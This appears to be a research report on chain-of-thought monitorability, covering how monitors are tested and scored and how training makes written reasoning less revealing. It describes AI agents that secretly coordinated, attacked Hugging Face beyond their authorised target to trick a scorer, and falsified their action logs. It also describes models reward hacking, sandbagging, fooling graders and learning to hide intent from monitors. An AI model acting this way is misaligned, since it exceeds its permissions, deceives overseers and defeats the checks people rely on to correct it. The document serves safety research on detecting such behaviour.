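The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues is a position paper and reports no new experiments. Its roughly 40 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as at government institutes, universities and nonprofits. The paper's main contribution is to distinguish two reasons why a monitor might find something in a model's chain of thought.

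The first reason is necessity. If a model cannot complete a task without writing, its reasoning has to pass through the text. The most severe risks probably involve such tasks. To sabotage a project or copy its own weights unnoticed, a model would have to plan ahead and anticipate how people might detect it. The second reason is propensity. Models tend to write down thoughts even when they don't need to. For example, a model that writes "Let's hack" before altering a simple test could probably have altered it without writing those words.

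Overseers can rely more on a model's need to reason in text than on its propensity to do so. A model that needs to write cannot simply stop, whereas a propensity can fade during training or change once a model detects that someone is reading. Korbak and colleagues list several ways CoT has already helped researchers. Monitors have caught models exploiting flaws in their reward functions and following malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Researchers have also used it to identify models that only pretended to share their developers' goals, tests that were broken, and cases where a model recognized that it was being tested. But it is unclear how much of this success comes from necessity rather than propensity, and therefore how much would survive in a model with a reason to keep its reasoning out of the text.

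Even when a model has to write out reasoning to complete a task, it might write only the harmless part and work out the rest internally. Some dangerous actions take little thought and may not require written reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. As models become able to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require writing. Models that know they are monitored might also disguise the reasoning they have to write. For these reasons, Korbak and colleagues warn that on tasks where a model doesn't need to write, a clean CoT is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

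The paper also argues that monitorability may be fragile because it could depend on how developers happen to train frontier models today. According to the paper, monitorability would probably suffer if developers greatly scale up reinforcement learning, reward particular kinds of reasoning text, train answers in ways that spill over into the reasoning, or adopt architectures that reason in internal vectors. The paper gives reasons to expect each effect but does not estimate how large the effects would be or when they would arrive.

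### Why an incomplete account can still be useful

Researchers have shown repeatedly that models leave out things that influenced their answers. A monitor doesn't need a CoT to include everything, though some conclude from these omissions that a CoT is too unfaithful to rely on. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and never writes that 2 × 2 = 4. Its CoT is not fully faithful because it omits a fact the model used, but a monitor that also knows the fact can still follow the calculation.

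A CoT can also contain everything relevant but be written in French, in which case a monitor that reads only English would learn nothing from it. Guan and colleagues therefore distinguish failures where the relevant information is missing from failures where the monitor cannot understand it. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model. Guan and colleagues add that complete faithfulness is hard or perhaps impossible to measure, since nobody has a full account of the model's internal computation to compare the text with.

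In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a language model to rate each chain of thought (CoT) on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the CoT, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They checked the ratings on CoTs they had deliberately degraded, then rated several frontier models on difficult benchmarks. The models scored highly.

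The ratings from Emmons and colleagues are an easy way to notice if a new training method makes reasoning harder to follow. But a CoT can include every step a reader needs to reproduce an answer and still omit the model's motive for giving it. Emmons and colleagues present the ratings as a complement to tests against models that try to evade monitoring, not as a replacement.

### Three ways to test a monitor

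Testing whether a monitor is right requires knowing what the model did and sometimes why. OpenAI's researchers built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments in total, that obtain this information in three ways.

Outcome-property evaluations are the simplest. In one environment, the researchers give the model a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly. If the tests pass anyway, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor should find evidence of that. In another, they give the model a copy of OpenAI's codebase and instruct it to carry out sabotage alongside its real task. They then ask the monitor, which can't see that instruction, to look for signs of sabotage.

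Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one physics question, the model has to calculate the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres during its lifetime. Experts listed three valid routes to the answer, each based on particular results in special relativity. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly took one of the three, and the monitor should be able to find that route in the model's reasoning. These questions involve no misbehaviour, which will be useful if future models misbehave too rarely in tests for researchers to measure how well monitors catch them.

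Intervention evaluations change one thing in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer. For example, the researchers might add a hint to a four-option question, saying that a Stanford professor has indicated the answer is D. Suppose the model chooses D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The increase of 60 percentage points means that at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or about 71%, are due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones, because the model would sometimes have chosen D anyway. The researchers give a monitor full marks for detection if it flags at least 71% of the D answers. A monitor that flagged 60% would score 0.60 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.85.

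To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tell the monitor that the model received the hint even when it did not. A monitor that assumes the hint worked will then raise false alarms on answers the model gave without it.

### Scoring with g-mean²

The researchers combine the results in a score called g-mean², which in its basic form is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour being monitored that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 0.

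G-mean² was chosen as the score because models misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of cheating and clears 99% of honest work. If a model cheats in half of 10,000 attempts, the monitor raises 4,950 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If another model cheats in 1% of 10,000 attempts, the same monitor raises 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones. G-mean² is 0.98 for both models. F1, a common score that combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that are correct, falls from 0.99 for the first model to 0.66 for the second, although the second model's cheating is no harder to detect.

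A monitor with a high g-mean² can still create a lot of work for overseers, since half the alarms about the second model are false. The researchers say, from experience rather than measurement, that false alarms from similar monitors have not been a big problem on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Guan and colleagues later corrected the score for intervention evaluations. When a hint has no real effect on a question, it will still appear to have one about half the time by chance. The original method kept those cases and penalized monitors for missing an influence that did not exist. In one training run, this made monitorability appear to fall on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, when the model had almost stopped sandbagging. They now use 60% of the samples for each question to decide whether the effect is real, and calculate the score from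 the other 40%. With this method, the later part of the run has too few valid questions to report a score.

The researchers also checked whether the evaluations would detect a model that had learned to hide its reasoning. They trained one model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, by rewarding reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its CoT became much shorter and then turned into repeated filler words such as "Weasel", and its score dropped sharply. They penalised a second model for mentioning three specific topics, and it got worse on only one of the 13 evaluations, so a narrower set of tests could easily have missed the decline.

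### How much the reasoning adds

The researchers compared monitors that saw only the CoT, monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did moderately at best, while those that saw only the CoT did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. The researchers use the action-only result to estimate how well overseers could monitor models that stopped reasoning in text. They think it casts doubt on whether developers could safely use future systems under those conditions without much better monitors.

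Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and monitors did worst where models had little need to reason. In one set of environments, the tools or information needed for a task were missing, and some models claimed to have finished it anyway. A model can tell that lie without planning, and the researchers found cases where the CoT showed no sign of it. In the other outcome-property evaluations, the few misses they found seemed to be labeling errors. Monitors also had great difficulty telling when a model had changed its moral judgement of a story to please the user, perhaps because agreeing with someone also takes little reasoning. Both results fit the distinction between necessity and propensity.

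Follow-up questions can help monitors get more out of a model's CoT. After a model had answered, researchers asked it questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", then gave the monitor both its reply and its reasoning about the question. Detection improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. It improved less when the monitor saw only the reply, so the models apparently disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies.

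The CoT may be particularly valuable when the monitor is weaker than the model it watches, which will often happen if developers use older, more trusted models to oversee new ones. As the researchers gave monitors more time to think, those that could read the CoT improved faster than those that saw only actions.

These results have several limitations. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models. That could explain why OpenAI's models tended to score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. The evaluations may not closely resemble actual use, and models may recognise some as tests. The models also date from 2025.

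Reading more text can also mislead a monitor, as may have happened in the UK AISI simulation with GPT-6 Astra. During training, the OpenAI researchers saw a few cases in which a model's final response included text that was apparently written to fool the grader and also fooled their monitors. They suggest combining monitors that are given different information. A plausible excuse in the CoT cannot mislead a monitor that reads only actions, but that monitor will miss much that the CoT would have revealed.

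### Smaller models that reason for longer

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can go unwritten. To test whether this makes larger models harder to monitor, the researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of about 100. They trained all the models on the same reinforcement learning tasks in mathematics, science and coding, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that performed equally well. They found that developers can get the same performance from a smaller model that reasons at greater length, and that this reasoning is easier to monitor.

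The depth argument suggests why. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can take up to 100,000 sequential steps, and so can a 50-layer model that writes 2,000. The two may not be equally capable, but the second gives overseers twice as much text and takes at most 50 steps between tokens, compared with 100 for the first.

A developer that has the extra computing power the smaller model needs could instead use it to let the larger model reason for longer, which would make the larger model slightly more capable than the smaller one. Choosing the smaller model gives up that small difference in capability for much better monitorability. Developers already decide which model to deploy and how long it reasons, so they could make this choice today without a new training method.

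The evidence for the trade is still thin. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, which may have been chance. They measured capability on the kinds of tasks the models had trained on, so the result may differ on other tasks. They also did not count the time users would spend waiting for longer reasoning, which some developers may care about more than the cost of computation.

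### Reading the agents' reasoning after the Hugging Face attack

Tests like these measure whether a monitor can answer a question that researchers chose in advance. An investigation in August 2026 suggests what readable reasoning offers when nobody knows beforehand what to look for. In July, OpenAI ran thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test with many impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate.

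Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. The messages and actions showed much of what the agents had done, and the reasoning helped explain why.

Judging from the transcripts, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 expressed interest in solutions or other agents' records. Agents could have several motives, and interest in the scorer was the main one for about 60 of them. These figures are approximate, because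 an AI model classified the motives and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail.

The reasoning also showed that the agents had not simply misunderstood their instructions. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Others questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

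The CoT mattered most for interpreting the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying records was always about deceiving the scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up such a check. An investigator who saw only the actions might conclude that the agents were hiding from people. The motive does not excuse the behaviour, but it affects what a developer should fix, because preventing cheating on impossible tasks requires different measures from stopping models that are trying to escape human oversight.

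At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified actions, all apparently small tests. A separate search found no agents reasoning about manipulating their CoT to fool the scorer, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The search could not rule out manipulation that the agents never wrote about, but the reasoning may have been a more reliable record than the action log in this incident. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents left their CoT alone, but suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about it because OpenAI tries to avoid training on CoT. If so, this is a practical benefit of leaving the reasoning out of the reward.

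The reasoning was readable but hard to follow, because agents wrote in clipped fragments full of names and terms they had invented. The investigators could not understand parts of some passages. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them and pick out passages for people to check. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days.

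The AI reader made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR's Hjalmar Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A person might have read the same passages more sceptically, but people could not have read them all in the time available.

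Readable reasoning also did not prevent the attack. According to The Indian Express, the agents hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it does not show whether a monitor was reading the reasoning at the time or what it might have missed. It shows only that the reasoning could be read afterwards and helped outsiders understand the agents' motives within days.

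Future investigators may be able to trust their AI readers even less. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the work, but he doubts investigators will be able to say the same of future models.

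## How does training make written reasoning less informative?

The agents in the Hugging Face attack may not have tampered with their CoTs because OpenAI tries not to train on CoTs. But keeping the CoT out of the reward does not fully protect it, because reinforcement learning changes everything a model writes, including text that no grader reads.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and each answer receives a score. Training makes every token in an attempt, including the reasoning, more likely if the answer scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. Suppose two of eight attempts score 1 and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of every token in the other six with a weight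 of 0.25.

A phrase that appears only in the reasoning of the two successful attempts becomes more common, whether or not it helped. A phrase that appears in all eight gets two pushes up of 0.75 and six pushes down of 0.25, which cancel out. Training therefore doesn't tend to keep reasoning informative. Text can survive because it helps the model score or because nothing pushes against it, whether or not it still matches the model's behaviour.

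Training that rewards outcomes does not always make reasoning less informative. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which it made chains of thought more faithful at first and then stopped helping. The models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English, which is one reason they worry about scaling up such training.

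### Penalising what the reasoning says

The most direct way to change a CoT is to include it in the reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (March 2025), which studied reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task. Penalising "bad thoughts" taught models to hide their intent.

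Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and writing about the cheat loses half a point. A model that cheats openly gets 0.5, and one that cheats without mentioning it gets 1. Training will therefore favour the silent cheat as long as the model can carry it out without writing the plan down.

According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cheating that takes several steps of reasoning and much exploration often shows up in the CoT, and supervising the CoT can reduce it in those cases. But excessive pressure risks leading the model to hide its intentions. Fewer signs of cheating in the CoT could therefore mean that the model cheats less or that it has stopped writing about cheating, and developers can tell which only by checking its behaviour separately.

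### Reasoning that reaches graders by accident

Developers can also put pressure on the CoT without meaning to. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the CoT in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

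Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its own reasoning. This is good evidence that the model was not encoding information in its exact wording on those problems, but it does not show whether the model had learned to leave things out.

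Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's CoT in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's CoT was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research argues that someone who read 100 random samples of the reward code's input would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of samples were affected, the chance of seeing no affected samples among the 100 would be about 1 in 4,000. The same check would miss the smaller error at least 99% of the time.

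OpenAI had a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues reported in May 2026 that some of OpenAI's grader models had been able to read the CoTs of the models in training. OpenAI discovered this by running a new detection system on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's conclusion that the effect was probably small. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

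OpenAI reached its conclusion mainly because access to the CoT had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no difference in monitorability. The reviewer says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had caused.

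The remaining concern is effects too rare for these tests to detect. The reviewer imagines a model that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that marks down only those attempts. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, without any change in its monitorability score. A monitor could probably still catch the model taking a harmful action, but developers would have lost evidence of the model's dangerous goal. The reviewer considers this kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

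Small percentages are also less reassuring in a very large training run. The reviewer guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens, 1.5% of which is 150 billion. If the CoT influenced the grader's scores by as much as 1%, the pressure would be comparable to training directly on the CoT for 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI ran experiments in which graders could read the CoT. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties but notes that others, such as rare mentions of bad goals, may change faster.

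### Training on answers alone

A developer could fix all these errors and still change the CoT by training on answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. If training makes a model's answers more polite, more confident or less willing to mention a subject, those habits can spread to its reasoning, an effect often called spillover. Drori and colleagues described it in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025), and Redwood Research treats it as an established effect that could well matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading.

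Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a similar guess about Anthropic's models. He thinks they write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mainly because they do not distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the space for the answer. Training on answers would then also affect the reasoning. He does not measure how much of the difference comes from this spillover.

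Training can also shape the CoT indirectly, through human raters and earlier models. Korbak and colleagues note that human raters who see the CoT may prefer answers with pleasant reasoning. A reward model trained on those ratings may pass on that preference even though it is never shown a CoT. Developers also train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model can inherit reasoning habits that an earlier training mistake produced. This makes such mistakes harder to undo, because correcting the grader does not change the text that earlier models have already written.

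### Rewards for short reasoning

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to reward short reasoning. A length penalty applies regardless of what the CoT contains, but a model that has to save words may drop the ones a monitor needs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting evidence from earlier work. MacDermott and colleagues found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to reward hack while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

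Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They applied length pressure in three ways. One cut off any response that passed a fixed limit. Another put a target length in the prompt and penalised the model for responses that were longer or shorter. The last rewarded correct responses for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

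The faithfulness score measures how much a CoT helps other models predict the trained model's answer to a similar question. If the predictions are right 60% of the time without the CoT and 76% with it, the CoT has added 16 of the 40 percentage points needed to reach 100%, so the score is 40%. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In Olmo3-7B, the prompted targets that shortened reasoning by about 70% lowered the score from 38.4% to around 21%.

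The trained models' reasoning became less useful for predicting their answers mainly because the answers had become less consistent, not because the reasoning left out information. No explanation can predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in only 1% of the others. After training with a 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed that factor reliably.

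Monitorability declined less. In one test, the prompt included information about the user's opinions, and a monitor that read only the CoT had to judge whether that information had changed the answer. Scores on g-mean², which combines the cases a monitor catches with those it correctly clears, fell by no more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. A model needs only a sentence to mention what a user thinks, so this information remains in the CoT even under a tight length limit.

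In the other test, medical questions included a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Monitorability usually fell by 0.1 or less, but it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models with the shortest target, 512 tokens. With that target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning had ignored the remark in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds. The size of the loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how short the reasoning was. A developer could probably shorten reasoning moderately without losing much monitorability, though Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test models acting as agents.

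### When the reward is wrong

The CoT can also become a poor guide when the developer puts no pressure on it but makes a mistake in the reward for answers. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this by training two copies of the same model on the same prompts. The control copy received a reward that matched the stated task, and the other received a misspecified reward, one that favoured different behaviour. They used three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA, on three tasks:

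- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit, between 909 and 1,472 words depending on the model. The true reward paid for staying within the limit, and the misspecified one paid for exceeding it.
- **Judging.** The model divided one point between two responses that people had rated equally, one from Gemini and one from Claude. The true reward was highest for an even split, and the misspecified one for giving Gemini 0.9. An even split still earned 0.6 under the misspecified reward, so the model gained 0.4 by becoming biased.
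- **Coding.** The model solved programming problems, each with ten tests. The true reward paid for passing all ten, and the misspecified one paid only for code that passed at least one and failed at least one.

As intended, models trained on the misspecified rewards learned to reward hack, doing so in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for the controls. GPT-5.6 Luna, a monitor that read the task and the CoT but not the answer, flagged only about 18% of the hacking runs. It did only slightly better overall than a weaker monitor, and no better on the judging task.

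On the length task, some answers were three times the limit even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. On the coding task, the two gpt-oss models sometimes drafted their solution in the chain of thought, where the monitor could check it. In other runs, their reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor no information.

Unlike Baker's models, Yan and Hewitt's were not punished for writing about what they were doing, so they had no incentive to hide it. The cancelling described earlier is a likely explanation for why their reasoning still didn't reveal it. If nearly every attempt talks about obeying the word limit, that talk appears in both high- and low-scoring attempts, so training does little to remove it. Meanwhile, training strengthens whatever makes answers longer. The model can learn to break the limit without ever writing that it means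 to, so a monitor looking for a stated intention will find none.

The models rarely cheated before training, so they had little to admit. As cheating became common, monitorability stayed low. The experiment therefore does not show models that first admitted to cheating and later stopped admitting it, as the word "degrades" in the paper's title might suggest.

Some of the information was in the CoT. Yan and Hewitt gave CoTs from the hacking models to the original, untrained models, which then wrote the answers. On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit 85 to 93% of the time, probably because the CoTs listed so many topics to cover. On the judging task, the CoT often ended with the biased score, which the untrained model copied. One such score is weak evidence of bias, because preferring Gemini's response could be an honest judgement. Comparing many runs might reveal the pattern,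 but the monitor read them one at a time.

The misspecified rewards were more extreme than most real mistakes. The coding reward gave no credit for a fully correct solution, whereas a real grader with weak tests usually rewards honest work as well as cheating. The behaviours also required little reasoning, and monitors were already known to do worst in such cases. Yan and Hewitt checked part of this by removing the word limit from the prompt, so that the prompt and the reward no longer conflicted. Average monitorability remained low, although it improved for gpt-oss-120b, which listed more topics in its reasoning.

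*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result with a more ordinary mistake. A model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing visible tests. It could either fix the code or pass those tests by storing the expected results in a table, which would fail hidden tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model often used the table but almost never mentioned it in its reasoning.

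### Training with a description of the reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to find out what the reward favours and train the model to write it down. The developer does not need to know in advance that anything is wrong. During a first training run, the developer saves answers and their scores at regular intervals. Another language model looks at the five prompts on which scores varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what earns a high score. The developer adds each description to the untrained model's prompt and keeps the one that raises that model's reward most. For one model on the length task, the chosen description was that responses exceeding the 1,351-word limit scored highly.

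The developer then trains the original model again, adding the description to the prompt in half of the attempts. Training treats those attempts as if the description had not been there, so the model learns to mention the reward when it sees an ordinary prompt. Yan and Hewitt first tried adding the description to every attempt, but nearly all the CoTs then mentioned the reward, whether the attempt scored high or low, so training did not reinforce mentioning it. Adding the description to only half of the attempts restored the difference between high- and low-scoring attempts that training relies on.

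After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacking runs instead of 18%. Yan and Hewitt report two versions of g-mean². One measures whether the monitor can tell which runs contain reward hacking, and it rose on average from 0.13 to 0.37. The other measures whether the monitor can tell which reward the model was trained on, and it rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The table gives the average of the three models for each task.

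| Task | Detecting hacking, before | After | Detecting the wrong reward, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The two scores differ most on coding because of how the experiment defined hacking. Some models wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" and then produced code that failed all ten tests. This did not count as a hack because the reward required passing at least one test. Under the first score, the monitor's correct reading of the CoT therefore counted as a false alarm.

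Some other alarms really were false. On the judging task, the description of the true reward told the control models to aim for a tie regardless of quality, so the monitor flagged the reasoning of models that were doing what the developer wanted. The remedy also makes hacking easier to see, which helps only if someone acts on it, but lowers the average hacking rate only from 87% to 79%.

The method requires a second training run, and it depends on a language model working out the flaw from a few examples. Each experiment had one simple flaw that applied to every prompt. Frontier training combines many kinds of tasks, and a flaw that affects only a few of them would be harder to describe. When the description is accurate, a developer may do better to correct the reward than to train a model to say that it is exploiting the flaw.

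### Which pressures can a rule prevent?

A developer can make a rule against scoring the CoT. Korbak, Carroll and Baker refer to OpenAI's "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of its frontier reasoning models. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that such a rule also needs automatic enforcement. Redwood Research suggests changing only the CoT in a sample of attempts and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Developers can also limit how far they shorten reasoning, if they are willing to pay for the extra tokens.

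No rule of this kind can remove spillover, because developers have to train on answers and the same model writes the reasoning. Developers also can't guarantee that every reward is correct. Anthropic checks its training tasks for flaws in advance and fixed numerous problems before training Mythos Preview, but it acknowledges that some flawed tasks got through. In a separate test, its training monitor reliably detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. Better checks reduce the number of wrong rewards, but any that remain can teach a model something that does not appear in its reasoning.

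Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers repair these mistakes after noticing them in CoTs, this could select for less revealing reasoning over successive training runs. The mistakes that remain would tend to be the ones that models exploit without writing about them. Developers should still repair what they find, but a drop in visible hacks would then be weaker evidence that models were cheating less.

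### How far the results apply to frontier models

Experiments on small or open models can establish cause and effect, which frontier developers' reports usually cannot. Yan and Hewitt changed only the reward, so it must have caused the difference between the two copies. They also repeated each run from three random starting points and found the same failure in models from two developers. Their results show that a misspecified reward can produce hacking that the CoT does not reveal, but not how often this happens in frontier training, where the mistakes are different and developers use monitors and other safeguards.

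The amount of training differs as well. The longest runs in the experiment included about 100,000 attempts of at most 8,192 tokens each, or no more than 840 million tokens. If Redwood Research's guess of ten trillion tokens is right, GPT-5.4 Thinking had roughly 12,000 times as much training. More training gives weak pressures longer to act, so small experiments could underestimate the damage, but they could also overestimate it because researchers design them to produce the failure they want to study.

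Frontier developers could narrow this gap without publishing their models. OpenAI has tested how different amounts of grading pressure affect CoTs. Redwood Research asks it to repeat those experiments on the properties that most concern overseers, such as whether a bad goal that a model rarely expresses still appears in its CoT.

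## Can a model reason without writing it down?

A developer who keeps every grader away from a model's chain of thought (CoT) can still have less of it to read if the model needs to write less. All transformers do some of their reasoning internally, between one token and the next. Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that stays in a model's internal vectors instead of its text, and developers can increase it in several ways.

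The mildest change is to have the model do more reasoning in a single pass, by adding layers or training the existing ones better. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and that nobody objected to the extra depth. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. A model with latent feedback still writes tokens, but also passes its last internal vector to the next step. The most drastic change is to stop writing intermediate steps and pass on only vectors.

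These designs can be compared by their opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* treats it as a proxy for how much sequential reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. The table applies this measure to the 100-layer model from the earlier example. Each layer counts as one step, and the model generates 1,000 tokens, or 1,000 vectors in the last row.

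| Design | What the first layer receives at the next step | Longest chain of steps that avoids the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The written token | 100 |
| All layers looped twice | The written token | 200 |
| Latent feedback | The written token and the last vector | 100,000 |
| Vectors in place of written steps | The last vector | 100,000 |

In a looped model, the unwritten chain of reasoning still ends at every token. With latent feedback, the chain can continue through the vectors from the first token to the last, even though the model writes the same number of tokens.

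### How looping works

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model released in July 2026, has one of the simplest looped designs. According to Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, a token's vector passes through 22 transformer blocks (called layers earlier in this report), then through the same 22 again. The model chooses the next token after these 44 block applications. The 23rd application uses the same weights as the first but produces a different result because its input has already been through all 22 blocks.

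Looping saves memory for weights, but not memory for attention or computation. Nanbeige4.2-3B stores about half as many block weights as a model with 44 separate blocks, but takes about as much computation to run. To look back at earlier tokens, a transformer stores two vectors per token for each block, called keys and values, in the KV cache. The second pass produces different keys and values from the first, so the model has to store both sets. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that looping effectively doubled peak attention memory. As a result, the model couldn't do agentic tasks on the Apple computers he tested until he changed how it processed long prompts.

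The 2.6-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's Ouro runs its 48 blocks four times per token, for 192 block applications. A learned gate can select the output of an earlier pass, so in principle the model could stop early on easy tokens. Raschka notes that the released code computes all four passes anyway.

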